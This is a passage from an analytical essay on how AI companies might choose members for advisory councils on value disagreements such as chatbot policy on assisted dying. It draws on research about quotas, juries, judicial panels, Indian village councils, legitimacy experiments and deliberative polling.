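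They then measured how far each panel's mix of climate concern was from the population's, using total variation distance:

TV = ½ × Σ |*p* − *q*|

Here *p* is the share of the panel at a given level of concern, *q* is the share of the population at that level, and the sum runs over all four levels. The result is the fraction of panel members who would have to be replaced by people with a different level of concern for the panel to match the population. In the population, 38 per cent were very concerned, 44 per cent fairly, 15 per cent not very and 4 per cent not at all. A panel with 20 very concerned members, 16 fairly concerned, four not very concerned and none not at all concerned would score about 0.12, so roughly five of its 40 members would have to be replaced.

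| Selection rule | Mean error in climate concern | Equivalent in seats out of 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery only | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Demographic quotas | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| Demographic and party quotas | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| Demographic, party and concern quotas | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

Panels that met all seven demographic quotas were no closer to the population's views than panels chosen by plain lottery. Party quotas hardly helped either, even though party and concern were moderately related in this population (Cramér's V was 0.261, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). When Kalayci and colleagues varied the panel size from 20 to 80 and made the quotas stricter or looser, neither demographic nor party quotas gave a consistent benefit.

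This happens because supporters of the same party differ in how concerned they are. Of the 355 Labour supporters in the population, 159 were very concerned, 158 fairly concerned and 38 less than fairly concerned. A quota can fix the number of Labour seats, but which Labour supporters fill them still depends on chance.

Sampling theory gives a rough idea of how much a quota should help. Let *b* be the share of the variation in a view that lies between groups. Filling seats in proportion to group size removes only that share of the sampling variance, so the typical error shrinks to √(1 − *b*) times its former size. For party, squaring Cramér's V gives a rough *b* of about 0.07. The error should then fall by about 3.5 per cent, and in the simulation it fell by 3.1 per cent. The match is this close partly by luck, because averages over 250 panels are still somewhat noisy. Because of the square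 root, group quotas have a weak effect. To halve the error, the groups would have to account for three quarters of the variation.

These results have limits, most of which Kalayci and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents judged individual invented candidates rather than whole panels. Both samples were British, but the simulated population was a survey sample, not the UK public, and the exact errors apply only to that sample. A person can feel represented by someone without regarding a panel as legitimate. Climate concern depends partly on what people expect to happen, so it is a less pure example of a value than the disagreement between Brooks and Roberts over assisted dying.

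The simulation compares quotas with a lottery, but companies don't choose council members by lottery. A lottery favours no opinion, so its errors cancel out over many draws, whereas an executive who appoints members can favour the same opinions every time. Demographic quotas would stop the executive from appointing only men or only Californians, and would correct any resulting tilt in opinion, but the executive could still fill every quota with people who already agree with the company.

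### How much groups differ in their values

Other studies allow rough estimates of *b* for values in general. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) includes a benchmark that predicts people's answers to the European Social Survey from their age, gender, education, income and position on the left–right scale. Within countries, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.21 with the real answers. Squaring this suggests that these characteristics explain about 4 per cent of the variation in answers, even with political leaning included. Some of the most predictable items were how people felt about their household income and how healthy they were, which are closer to circumstances than to values.

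Similarly, an early version of *The Cultural Divide* used the General Social Survey to compare Americans by 11 characteristics, including gender, religion, ethnic origin, income and region, and described the differences between groups as "extremely small". In the published version, Desmet and Wacziarg (2021) found that the divides by religion and political orientation had grown in recent decades. So a quota on either may do more to make a body reflect the population's values now than it would have in the 1970s.

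Nationality seems to be more informative about values than education, income, age or gender. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) used World Values Survey data to compare pairs of groups that differed in only one recorded attribute. For each pair they calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' answers, which is zero when the answers have the same distribution and grows as the distributions separate. The average divergence was 0.478 for pairs that differed in country, 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. A randomly chosen pair that differed only in country would be further apart than a randomly chosen pair that differed only in gender about 92 per cent of the time.

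This is decent evidence that a council drawn from one country will miss a lot of opinion, whatever its balance of men and women. It is weaker evidence about how well a council with a seat for each country would capture opinion. Jian and colleagues kept groups of as few as 11 people in their main analysis, and if they did so here too, chance alone would inflate all five figures. The divergence between two groups also doesn't measure how much people within each group disagree.

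People in the same country disagree a great deal on at least one question about AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which covers nine countries, only about 5 per cent of the variation in public support for military AI lay between countries. Individual attitudes such as optimism about AI and hawkishness accounted for almost half of that 5 per cent. By the formula above, national quotas would cut a panel's typical error on this question by 2 to 3 per cent.

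The attribute that best predicts people's values also depends on the subject. According to *DVMap* (2026), another analysis of the World Values Survey, religion, income or occupation can predict values in a particular domain significantly better than country does. For a council on assisted dying, religion seems likely to predict members' values better than gender or region, but a company would need to test this on assisted dying specifically before relying on it.

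### Disagreement about how AI should behave

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) reports that when two or more people rated the same AI response on a five-point scale, their ratings differed in 85.3 per cent of cases. This figure includes one-point differences, so it is a better measure of how common disagreement is than of how deep it goes.

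In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions of how an AI model should behave, which English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote in their own words. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of the descriptions, and every other value came up in less than a quarter. Some people who asked for truth meant expert consensus, and others meant knowledge even if it was unpopular. People disagreed openly on two subjects. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. Of those who mentioned guardrails, meaning limits on what the AI will say, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent objected.

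Demographics predicted some of what people asked for. Men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than women to ask for a helpful, friendly AI. People with graduate or professional degrees were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness and 11.2 points less likely to ask for politeness. Some regional differences were larger. Respondents from Germanic Europe were 21.4 points more likely to ask for prudence, which included admitting uncertainty, and Latin Americans were 13.3 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. Men who mentioned guardrails also seemed more likely to have doubts about them, but this result depended on how the researchers treated mixed opinions.

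These gaps would change the make-up of a board only slightly. Suppose half the population are men, and 17 per cent of men and 29.5 per cent of women want a friendly AI. These figures reproduce the 12.5-point gap and the overall share of about 23 per cent. Gender then accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in who wants one. On average, a board of 20 men would have 3.4 members who wanted a friendly AI, and a board of ten men and ten women would have 4.65, so replacing half the men with women adds about one. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe their regressions as exploratory, and they had no hypotheses in advance. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately, and a person who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted.

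Some of the people whose ratings companies use to train and test AI models are consistently stricter than others. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much of that difference demographics explain across several sets of safety ratings. Demographics clearly improved predictions of the ratings in all but two of the datasets, but on average they explained only 5.25 per cent of the variation between raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) also reports a weak demographic signal for safety ratings, but a stronger one for toxicity, where age mattered most, and for ratings of how doctors talk to patients. A quota on age might therefore be useful for a panel on abusive language but do very little for one on dangerous advice.

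If demographics predict so little, people could be grouped by their values instead. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a person's past ratings and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict that person's other ratings. In four of the five datasets that included demographics, these descriptions held more useful information than all the demographic details combined. The exception was a survey of American political opinion, where the demographic details included political affiliation. Organisers often leave out this kind of attribute. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a large collection of people's preferences about AI from five countries, with subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity but not on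 education or political leaning.

Groups still matter. In *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2017) found in data from 76 countries that ethnicity predicts values, although values vary more within ethnic groups than between them. In a ProMarket article, Desmet and Wacziarg warn against dismissing these divides, which are small in most places, because countries where values differ more along ethnic lines tend to have more civil conflict and fewer public goods.

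A small difference between two groups' average opinions can also mean a large relative difference in how many of their members hold an unusual view. Suppose two groups are the same size, each group's opinions follow a bell curve, and group membership accounts for 5 per cent of the variation. The groups' averages are then a little under half a standard deviation apart. If 2.3 per cent of the second group hold a strong view that the first group leans towards, about 6.2 per cent of the first group hold it. Nearly three quarters of the people who hold the view then belong to the first group, so a board that excludes this group excludes most of them. But giving the group one seat probably won't bring the view onto the board, because about 94 per cent of the group don't hold it.

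### More combinations than seats

A fair draw can leave minority views off a small board, just as it can leave off minority groups. If 10 per cent of people hold a view, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen members holds it is 0.9 to the power *n*. Mansbridge points out that a lone member often needs allies, so the chance that at most one member holds the view is also worth calculating.

| Seats | Chance of no member with the view | Chance of one at most |
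| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 43% | 81% |
| 12 | 28% | 66% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 8% |

If members are chosen at random, a board needs 29 seats for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person who holds a view shared by 10 per cent of the population, and 46 seats for the same chance of including at least two. Most AI companies' ethics boards have fewer than 29 seats.

Quotas can guarantee seats only for the categories on the organisers' list, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as categories are added. Kalayci and colleagues recorded three categories of gender, four of age, three of area, five of ethnicity, three of disability, six of education and 12 regions, which combine into 38,880 possible profiles. Adding eight categories of party and four levels of climate concern raises the total to more than 1.2 million, of which a panel of 40 can include at most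 40.

Organisers avoid this problem by setting quotas for one attribute at a time, which is feasible but leaves gaps. Suppose a board of 20 must be half women and half under 45. Ten younger women and ten older men would meet both quotas, but the board would have no older women and no younger men. The number of possible combinations also grows quickly with opinions. Ten yes-or-no questions about what a chatbot should do have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a standing board of 20 that deals with all ten can include at most 20 of those sets, less than 2%.

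### Choosing members for their opinions

The simplest remedy is to set quotas for the opinion itself. In the simulated panels, this cut the error in climate concern by about 62 per cent compared with a plain lottery. Outsiders can also easily understand the balance, since a company could publish how many council members began on each side of the assisted dying question.

A few categories may be enough for some subjects. When Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into two clusters by their values, the clusters kept 60 per cent of the usable information about individual raters in a set of toxicity ratings and 51 per cent in the survey of political opinion. Clusters worked less well on a set of moral judgements that spans about 4,000 distinct values, which suggests that a quota for each of two camps may not capture a moral disagreement well.

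People's opinions on one subject also only partly predict their opinions on another. *ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) had AI models imitate 480 respondents to the World Values Survey. When a model inferred someone's answers on one topic from their demographics and their views on all the others, it was right 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.8 per cent without the demographics. These results depend on the models' ability to guess as much as on people's consistency, but they fit the finding that party quotas did little to make a body representative on climate concern. A company that balanced its council's views on assisted dying would have to rebalance the council before it took up political speech.

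The more serious difficulty is that people can lie about what they think. Suppose the public is evenly divided on assisted dying, so a 40-seat panel reserves 20 seats for each side. If the 1,000 volunteers include 950 supporters and only 50 opponents, a supporter has about a 2 per cent chance of a seat and an opponent has a 40 per cent chance. A supporter who claims to be an opponent therefore becomes almost 19 times as likely to get in. If 50 supporters do this, they will take about half the opponents' seats. The panel will then have about 30 supporters and 10 opponents, while the published figures still show 20 of each.

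Some people already misreport their demographics to get selected under quotas. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, relay anecdotes from assembly organisers about volunteers who falsely claim to belong to a marginalised group, especially when this is hard to check. These volunteers mostly seem to act alone, though that could change if sortition became more mainstream in politics. False claims about values would be harder to catch, because an organiser can ask for proof of age but no document proves that someone opposes assisted dying.

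The method of drawing the panel affects how much volunteers can gain by lying. LEXIMIN, the procedure that Kalayci and colleagues used, makes the least likely volunteers' chances of selection as high as possible. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) cites an earlier proof that, as the pool of volunteers grows, liars can raise their own chances under LEXIMIN from almost nothing to almost certain. The paper offers an alternative that limits this gain as far as any method can, under certain assumptions, though it still can't identify who is lying.

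Someone also has to write the question that sorts people into sides. The same public would probably divide differently over "Should a chatbot answer an adult's questions about assisted dying?" than over "Should a chatbot discuss ways to die with someone who may be vulnerable?" If the company picks the wording, then before anyone has applied, it has already influenced how many seats each side gets.

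An opinion quota selects members for the views they hold when they join, which in effect makes them delegates for those views. A member who later changes her mind upsets the balance, and if she keeps her view because she thinks the seat requires it, listening to the others has made no difference. One respondent to Kalayci and colleagues' first survey wanted to know more about a representative than "set attitudes and static opinions", including how and why they reach decisions. In the second survey, 261 people answered an open question about what else would help them judge a representative. The most common suggestion, from 27 of them, was qualities such as listening and openness. It's hard to see how a quota could select for these qualities, since it would rely on volunteers' descriptions of themselves and few would say they listen badly.

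On many questions about AI, people have no settled opinions on which to base a quota, so Mansbridge's argument for shared experience on new issues applies. An organiser who needs a panel on such a question soon may do better to recruit people whom the decision will affect in different ways, and ask for their opinions once they have formed some.

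## What difference does membership make to decisions and to their acceptance?

When a company recruits council members whom a decision will affect in different ways, their presence could change what the council decides. It could also change how willingly everyone else accepts the decision, even if the decision itself stays the same. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly in courts, juries and elected councils, where chance sometimes determines who sits and outsiders can see the results.

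Suppose a hospice nurse joins a council that is considering assisted dying, and its recommendation then shifts. She may have given her colleagues information, for example about how relatives behave around a dying patient, that led them to revise their estimate of the risks. She may simply have different preferences from her predecessor and have voted differently, while everyone else voted as before. Or her colleagues may have changed their behaviour without learning anything from her, perhaps by preparing more carefully or by deciding not to dissent in front of someone who knows more about death than they do.

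For a disagreement over values, it matters which of these happened, because the decision can change without anyone changing their mind.

### When the other members vote differently

Appeals in the American federal courts usually go to panels of three judges. In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) used judges' votes in 13 areas of law to ask whether women vote differently from men, and whether men vote differently when a woman sits with them. The women on these courts were more liberal on average, so a raw comparison would mislead. Boyd and her colleagues therefore tried to match each vote by a man on a mixed panel with a vote from the same year by a man of similar ideology and background on an all-male panel, in a case with the same lower-court result.

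They found no reliable difference of either kind in 12 of the 13 areas. The exception was sex discrimination in employment, where women were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable men to vote for the person alleging discrimination, and men became 12 to 14 points more likely to do so when a woman was on the panel. The regression results imply that, before any matching, men voted for that side about 30 per cent of the time on all-male panels and about 43 per cent when they sat with a woman. Women did so about 44 per cent of the time, so men and women on mixed panels voted almost alike.

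Boyd and colleagues compared these results with four accounts of why a judge's sex might matter.

| Account | Do women vote differently from men? | Do men change when a woman joins? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women have a distinct outlook | Yes, on most subjects | No |
| Women act for women as a group | Yes, on subjects of special concern to women | No |
| Women have relevant information | Yes, where their experience bears on the case | Yes, in the same cases |
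| Shared training outweighs sex | No | No |

Only the account based on information fits. It doesn't require the woman to persuade anyone, since her vote or even her presence may be enough of a cue. But the men could also have gone along with her to maintain good relations, which would produce much the same figures. To test that properly, Boyd and colleagues would have needed many panels with two women and one man, and there were hardly any.

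The areas without an effect include abortion, capital punishment and affirmative action, where judges probably disagree more about values than about what happened. An effect on colleagues' votes in workplace discrimination cases but not in abortion cases is roughly what one would expect if membership works by supplying facts. This contrast is weak evidence, though, because the analysis of men's votes on abortion had only 270 votes and could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on discrimination.

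Matching removes only the differences that researchers have recorded, and courts do not assign judges to panels truly at random. However, employers who see a woman on the panel may settle before it rules, which would hide part of the effect. Of more than 30 earlier analyses, about a third reported clear effects, a third had mixed results and a third found no effect.

Trial judges normally sit alone, so they have no colleagues to influence. Christina Boyd found that female and minority trial judges were more likely to rule for women and minorities in discrimination cases, according to LSE USApp's *Diverse Federal Trial Judges Are More Likely to Rule in Favor of Minorities and Women* (2016). Part of the difference therefore comes from the judges themselves, though the finding can't show whether the judges differ in what they know or in what they want.

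Juries provide better random variation in membership. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, studied more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010. Each trial began with a pool of about 27 residents, whose make-up varied by chance from day to day. When the pool had no Black members, juries convicted 81 per cent of Black defendants and 66 per cent of white defendants. When it had at least one, they convicted 71 per cent of Black defendants and 73 per cent of white defendants. After statistical adjustments, the gap between Black and white defendants was 16 percentage points when the pool had no Black members, and it disappeared when the pool had at least one.

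Surprisingly few Black people were enough to make this difference. Most of the pools with any Black members had only one or two, and the court seated six jurors. If jurors had been seated at random, about 22 to 40 per cent of those trials would have had at least one Black juror. Black defendants' conviction rate was 10 percentage points lower across all of those trials. If the seated Black jurors accounted for the whole difference, their presence must have cut the rate by 25 to 45 points in the trials where they served, which is a lot even for a jury that has to be unanimous.

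Some of the effect may therefore have arisen before the trial began. Lawyers can reject a limited number of candidates without giving a reason, and a prosecutor who uses one of these rejections on a Black candidate has one fewer to use on the other candidates. White jurors may also have behaved differently after seeing a more mixed pool. The study shows that composition mattered in these courts, but not whether this was because of jurors' information, their preferences or changed behaviour, because nobody recorded their deliberations. It also can't show which verdicts were correct.

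### When the member wants something different

A constitutional amendment in India created something closer to an experiment on preferences. It required states to reserve a third of village council headships for women, and officials picked the councils by taking every third one on a numbered list. In *Women as Policy Makers*, Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004) compared reserved and unreserved councils, using data from 161 councils in one district of West Bengal and 100 hamlets in one district of Rajasthan. Each council serves about 10,000 people and spends public money on things such as wells and roads.

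The study used the requests that men and women had brought to the council to measure what each group wanted. Requests are better evidence than questionnaire answers in one respect, because making a request takes effort. The shares below are of requests about public works.

| | Women's requests | Men's requests | Result with a reserved headship | Result without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drinking water, West Bengal | 31% | 17% | 23.8 facilities built or repaired per village | 14.7 |
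| Drinking water, Rajasthan | 54% | 43% | 7.3 facilities built or repaired per hamlet | 4.7 |
| Roads, West Bengal | 31% | 25% | 41% in good condition | 23% |
| Roads, Rajasthan | 13% | 23% | 90% in good condition | 98% |

The evidence on roads is the most persuasive. Councils with headships reserved for women had better roads in West Bengal, where women asked for roads more than men did, and worse roads in Rajasthan, where women asked for them less. If women were simply more diligent heads, or liked building things, the roads should have been better in both places. Men in West Bengal also asked for irrigation far more often than women did, but reserved councils there did not build significantly less of it, as would have been expected.

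Chattopadhyay and Duflo also tested whether female heads were just better listeners. They found that female heads leaned towards what women in the district generally wanted, but found no sign that they spent more on wells in villages where women had complained about wells than in villages where women had not. This suggests that the heads were acting on their own preferences. Inexperience, poorer backgrounds and a slim chance of re-election did not seem to explain the results either.

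In West Bengal, other women participated more under a female head. Their share of the people at village meetings rose from 6.9 to 9.8 per cent, and the share of villages where women had recently made a request rose from 11 to 20 per cent. In Rajasthan neither figure changed significantly.

These results are good evidence for substantive representation, since women got more of what they had asked for. They do not show that any disagreement was settled, because the men of Rajasthan who wanted better roads presumably still wanted them. The choice between wells and roads was also mostly a conflict of interests (women fetched the water and men travelled for work), which is easier to settle by compromise than a conflict over values.

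### Do the people who lose accept the decision?

People usually like decisions that go their way, whoever makes them. For a conflict of values, the important evidence is therefore whether losers accept a decision more readily when the body resembles them, and how much this narrows the gap between them and the winners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate their willingness to accept a decision out of 10, and that winners give 7 and losers give 3 when the body is unlike them. If losers give 4 when the body resembles them, and winners still give 7, resemblance has closed a quarter of the gap. If winners give 8 instead and losers still give 3, average acceptance rises by half a point, as it did in the first case (assuming an evenly split population), but resemblance has not helped people live with disagreement, because the losers are no more willing to accept the decision.

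In Norway, Arnesen and Peters (2018) tested several sources of acceptance together in *The Legitimacy of Representation*. People were more willing to accept a decision if the group making it resembled them and had expertise in the field, and if they themselves favoured the decision. A company with eight seats to fill may have to choose between more resemblance and more expertise, and giving up some of either could reduce acceptance.

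The experiment that comes closest to testing people on the losing side of a decision concerns gender. In *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2018) gave a representative sample of Americans an invented newspaper article about an eight-member state legislative committee reviewing penalties for sexual harassment. Depending on the version, the committee was all men or half women, and it either raised or lowered the penalties. The researchers asked respondents about the decision and, separately, whether the process was fair, whether they trusted the institution and whether they would go along with the result.

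People thought better of a decision to lower the penalties if women had been on the committee, but the committee's composition made no difference to what they thought of a decision to raise them. Both men and women, and both Republicans and Democrats, rated the process more highly when the committee was balanced, whatever it decided. *All Male Panels?* (2019), the full article by the same three researchers, concludes that women's equal presence "legitimizes decisions that go against women's interests".

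Women, the group that lower penalties would harm, were more willing to go along with them when women had helped to decide, which appears to support the case for representation. But the improvement in how people judged the decision itself was especially strong among men, who had less to lose. The researchers also divided respondents by gender, which is only a rough guide to who had lost, since some women presumably favoured lower penalties and many men opposed them.

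The result is also hard to apply to Brooks and Roberts because the experiment varied who sat on the committee and what it decided, but not how the women on it voted. A reader who sees that a balanced committee lowered the penalties may infer that its female members agreed, and so that the change can't be very bad for women. That is a reasonable inference about facts, but it differs from thinking "people like me argued against this and lost, and I accept it anyway". If readers had learned that all four women voted against the change, the balanced committee might have looked worse than the all-male one, because the men would have looked more like a bloc than if one woman had joined them or a casting vote had decided the matter.

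Clayton and colleagues repeated the experiment with a decision about penalties for mistreating farm animals. Women's presence did not affect people's opinions of the decision itself, but people again rated the process as fairer and were more willing to go along with the decision. So at least some of the benefit does not depend on women having special knowledge of the issue or a special stake in it. People seem to take the mix of members as a sign of a decent process.

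Research on citizens' assemblies has produced similar but less consistent findings. Kalayci and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pow, van Dijk and Marien, in which people who saw an assembly's members as "people like me" regarded it as more legitimate and were more willing to accept its outcome. This is an association, and the causation could run the other way, because someone who likes an assembly's recommendation may then decide that its members are like her. Experiments that vary what people know about the membership avoid this problem. Kalayci and colleagues cite Germann (2025) among the experiments showing that imbalances in members' demographics or attitudes can reduce legitimacy, though the effects differ between studies and between respondents. Attitudes are the relevant factor for Brooks. Even if a council had the right number of men his age, he might think it was stacked if he learned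 that nearly all its members had supported assisted dying from the start.

### Seats without power

If people accept a decision more readily because of who sat on a committee, without asking what those members did there, then a company can easily win acceptance by appointing a varied council that has no vote. This is the worry about ethics washing, and nothing in the farm-animal experiment suggests that readers would have noticed that a council had no vote. The worry is serious because people would believe more strongly in the body's right to decide even though nothing had strengthened that right.

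In 1993 West Bengal reserved a third of ordinary council seats for women, and women's share of the seats rose to 36 per cent. But only 196 of the 3,324 councils chose a woman as head, the only position with effective power. People regarded the experiment as a disappointment, and in 1998 the state reserved headships as well. Even a head, or Pradhan, could lack real power. Villagers called one who was a front for somebody else a "shadow Pradhan".

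Chattopadhyay and Duflo's model of village politics includes this difference between holding a seat and having influence. The policy that a council adopts is

*x* = *αω* + (1 − *α*)*μ*

where *ω* is the policy the head wants, *μ* is the policy the local elite wants, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the head's influence. The same formula can describe a company's council. Put the policies on assisted dying on a scale from 0 (the chatbot refuses to discuss it) to 1 (it discusses it freely). Suppose the company, worried about lawsuits, wants 0.2 and a new member wants 0.9. If her influence is 0.5, the policy moves to 0.55. If it is 0.05, the policy moves to 0.235, and users would probably not notice. The announcement of her appointment could be identical in both cases.

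In the model, candidates also weigh the burden of standing against what they could achieve. If a head has too little influence to justify that burden, no woman stands even for a reserved post, and the elite gets what it wants. A specialist with a busy hospice to run might likewise decline a seat on a council whose advice the company can ignore. Those who accept such seats may then disproportionately be people who don't mind being ignored or who want the credential.

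Defenders of representation can reply that leaving people out has drawbacks too. In the harassment experiment, an all-male committee that raised the penalties, as campaigners for women might have wanted, was still rated lower on fairness and trust than a balanced committee. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo later extended this work to 12 democracies and more than 17,000 respondents in *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (2025), which compares all-male local councils with balanced ones, some of them elected under quotas. According to the American Political Science Association's summary, *What Voters Really Think About Gender Quotas*, citizens strongly preferred balanced councils even when quotas had produced the balance, although critics had argued that quotas would taint a council's decisions.

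Exclusion can also seriously damage decisions, judging by the Florida trials. Black defendants faced a higher risk of conviction if they happened to draw an all-white jury pool, which depended on the day their trial began. For them, that added risk was a more serious problem than any loss of public trust in juries.

The objection and the reply are compatible, since people may be right to distrust an all-male committee and still trust a balanced one too much. The honest course for a company is to give varied members some power and publish what they did with it, including any cases where management overruled them. This may well earn less acceptance than simply publicizing how varied the members are. But users could check the basis for their acceptance, and it would be less likely to collapse if a journalist found out that the council had unanimously opposed a product.

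### From courts and villages to an AI company's council

AI companies' councils differ from the bodies in these studies in how members arrive and in what their views count for.

| Body | Who puts the member there | What the member's view counts for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American appeals panel | The president and Senate appoint judges; the court assigns them to panels | One vote in three |
| Florida jury | A random draw of residents, less those whom lawyers reject | One vote in six, with unanimity required |
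| Indian village council | Villagers elect the council, which chooses a woman as head | One vote, plus the only full-time post |
| AI company's advisory council | Usually the company | Advice, which the company can reject |

The effect of members' preferences is the least likely to carry over to AI governance bodies. Female village council heads in West Bengal built more wells because they wanted wells, and the local elite could not limit the candidates to those who preferred irrigation. A company that chooses its own council can select members who share its preferences. The Indian results would be more relevant if members were drawn at random or nominated by outsiders.

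Members have a better chance of influencing a company when they offer information. Even a company that doesn't intend to change its values would normally want to know that its chatbot misreads a common question from dying patients, at least to avoid lawsuits. The appeals panels suggest that colleagues can take such knowledge seriously from a single member. But federal judges hold their posts for life, and the men on the panel could not remove a woman who told them something inconvenient. A council member on a renewable two-year term has to consider whether bringing bad news too often will hurt her chances of reappointment.

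We don't know whether colleagues would behave differently around her. Judges vote under their own names and have to explain their rulings, but members of a company's council often meet in private and may never vote, so outsiders may have little to observe. A company that handles many similar cases could find out by assigning them at random, much as chance did in Florida, to small panels with different mixes of members and publishing the results.

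The gap is wider still on acceptance. Clayton and colleagues' respondents judged elected bodies, which have some claim to decide whatever their share of women. People may give a company less credit for balance if they know that it chose the members, or they may not think about it. Clayton and colleagues' method could settle much of this. Researchers could recruit people who oppose a chatbot's policy on assisted dying and tell all of them that the company's council has approved it. They could vary whether two members who shared the respondents' view argued against the policy and lost, whether the council had a vote or only gave advice, and whether the company or a lottery picked its members. With eight groups, they would need about 175 people in each, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. That is not many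 more people than Kalayci and colleagues had in their first survey.

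## Do diverse members come to agree when they deliberate?

The experiments on acceptance tested outsiders who had read about a decision, but members of a body may spend months talking with people who disagree with them. If Brooks and Roberts both joined the council on assisted dying, the discussions could bring their views closer together, leave them unchanged or push them further apart.

Deliberation is discussion in which people give one another reasons before a decision. Fishkin (2025), in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical*, asks participants to treat one another as moral equals, consider evidence and stay open to changing their minds, and argues that this can reduce polarisation. Theorists have disagreed about how much agreement to expect from deliberation. Jon Elster described an ideal in which rational discussion tends towards unanimity, so nobody needs to count votes.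 Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, cite others, such as Bernard Manin, who saw discussion as a prelude to majority rule.

### How a deliberative poll works

Fishkin invented the deliberative poll, which measures what discussion does to people's opinions. It has five steps:

1. Researchers interview a random sample of the population and invite them to a weekend event.
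2. They send participants briefing materials with arguments for and against each option.
3. Participants talk in small, randomly assigned groups. Moderators stop anyone from dominating, and steer the group neither towards consensus nor away from it.
4. The groups put questions to panels of experts and policy-makers who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original questions again.

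A citizens' assembly has much in common with a deliberative poll, but it usually lasts longer, and its members write recommendations and vote on them. According to Democracy Journal, participants in a deliberative poll don't vote because no political authority is waiting for their judgement. Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, regards the polls as little more than interactive surveys because participants can't build proposals together. That criticism is fair if the aim is to make policy. But a questionnaire has an advantage over a negotiated text for finding out whether people changed their minds, because participants don't have to compromise to complete it.

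### Agreeing about the disagreement

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) used nine deliberative polls, covering 13 issues, to test whether discussion produces meta-agreement. One of the colleagues was Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling and so was helping to evaluate his own method. People discussing electricity, for instance, might learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They might then come to place the three on the same scale, from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean, even if they prefer opposite ends of it.

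The researchers measured this with a simple fraction:

*S* = *m* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of participants and *m* is the largest number of them whose rankings all fit one ordering. If 100 people rank the three chatbot policies (refuse, inform neutrally, discuss freely) and at most 80 of their rankings fit a single ordering, *S* is 0.8. With three options and no ties, *S* is always at least two thirds.

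| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in *S* | Better-informed half | Less-informed half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, such as Texas electricity policies | 7 | +0.141 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate: goals for Texas's electricity supply | 3 | +0.116 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High: the British monarchy, Australia's head of state and an airport in New Haven | 3 | −0.006 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

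The last two columns divide participants by how many factual questions they answered correctly afterwards. They leave out three of the low-attention issues because those had too few factual questions.

Across all 13 issues, *S* rose by 0.101 on average. Opinions also changed a good deal. On eight issues, the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote was different after the discussion. But participants did not generally converge on a favourite, so convergence doesn't explain the rise in *S*. List and colleagues measured agreement by summing the squares of the shares of people who put each option first, which gives 1 if everyone has the same favourite. This index rose on only four issues and fell by 0.046 on average.

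A comparison of two groups in New Haven suggests that most of the increase in *S* came from the discussions at the event rather than from what participants read at home before the weekend. Half of the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with how towns should share tax revenue.

The bottom row of the table is discouraging for a council on assisted dying. List and colleagues had predicted little gain on familiar issues, because people have already argued about them with friends and family, and assisted dying is a familiar issue. But three issues are very few, and better-informed participants moved towards a shared ordering even on those. What a chatbot should say about assisted dying is also a much newer question than whether the law should allow it, so discussion may do more to organise people's views on the chatbot question than on the legal one.

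Dryzek and Niemeyer use a broader idea, which they call meta-consensus. It can mean that people accept an opponent's values as legitimate, accept an opponent's factual beliefs as credible, or agree on the options and the dimension along which to compare them. List and colleagues measured something close to this last kind of agreement. Accepting an opponent's values as legitimate may matter more when the conflict is about values.

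Dryzek and Niemeyer's best example is a dialogue about HIV policy in Colorado. A mediator brought together 60 to 70 people, including gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists wanted to treat AIDS as a public health issue, while the Christians thought it was entirely a moral one. After months of meetings, neither side had changed its values, but they agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral perspectives. They also accepted a package that included moral education in schools and sexually explicit material for gay men, although each side still objected to one of those measures.

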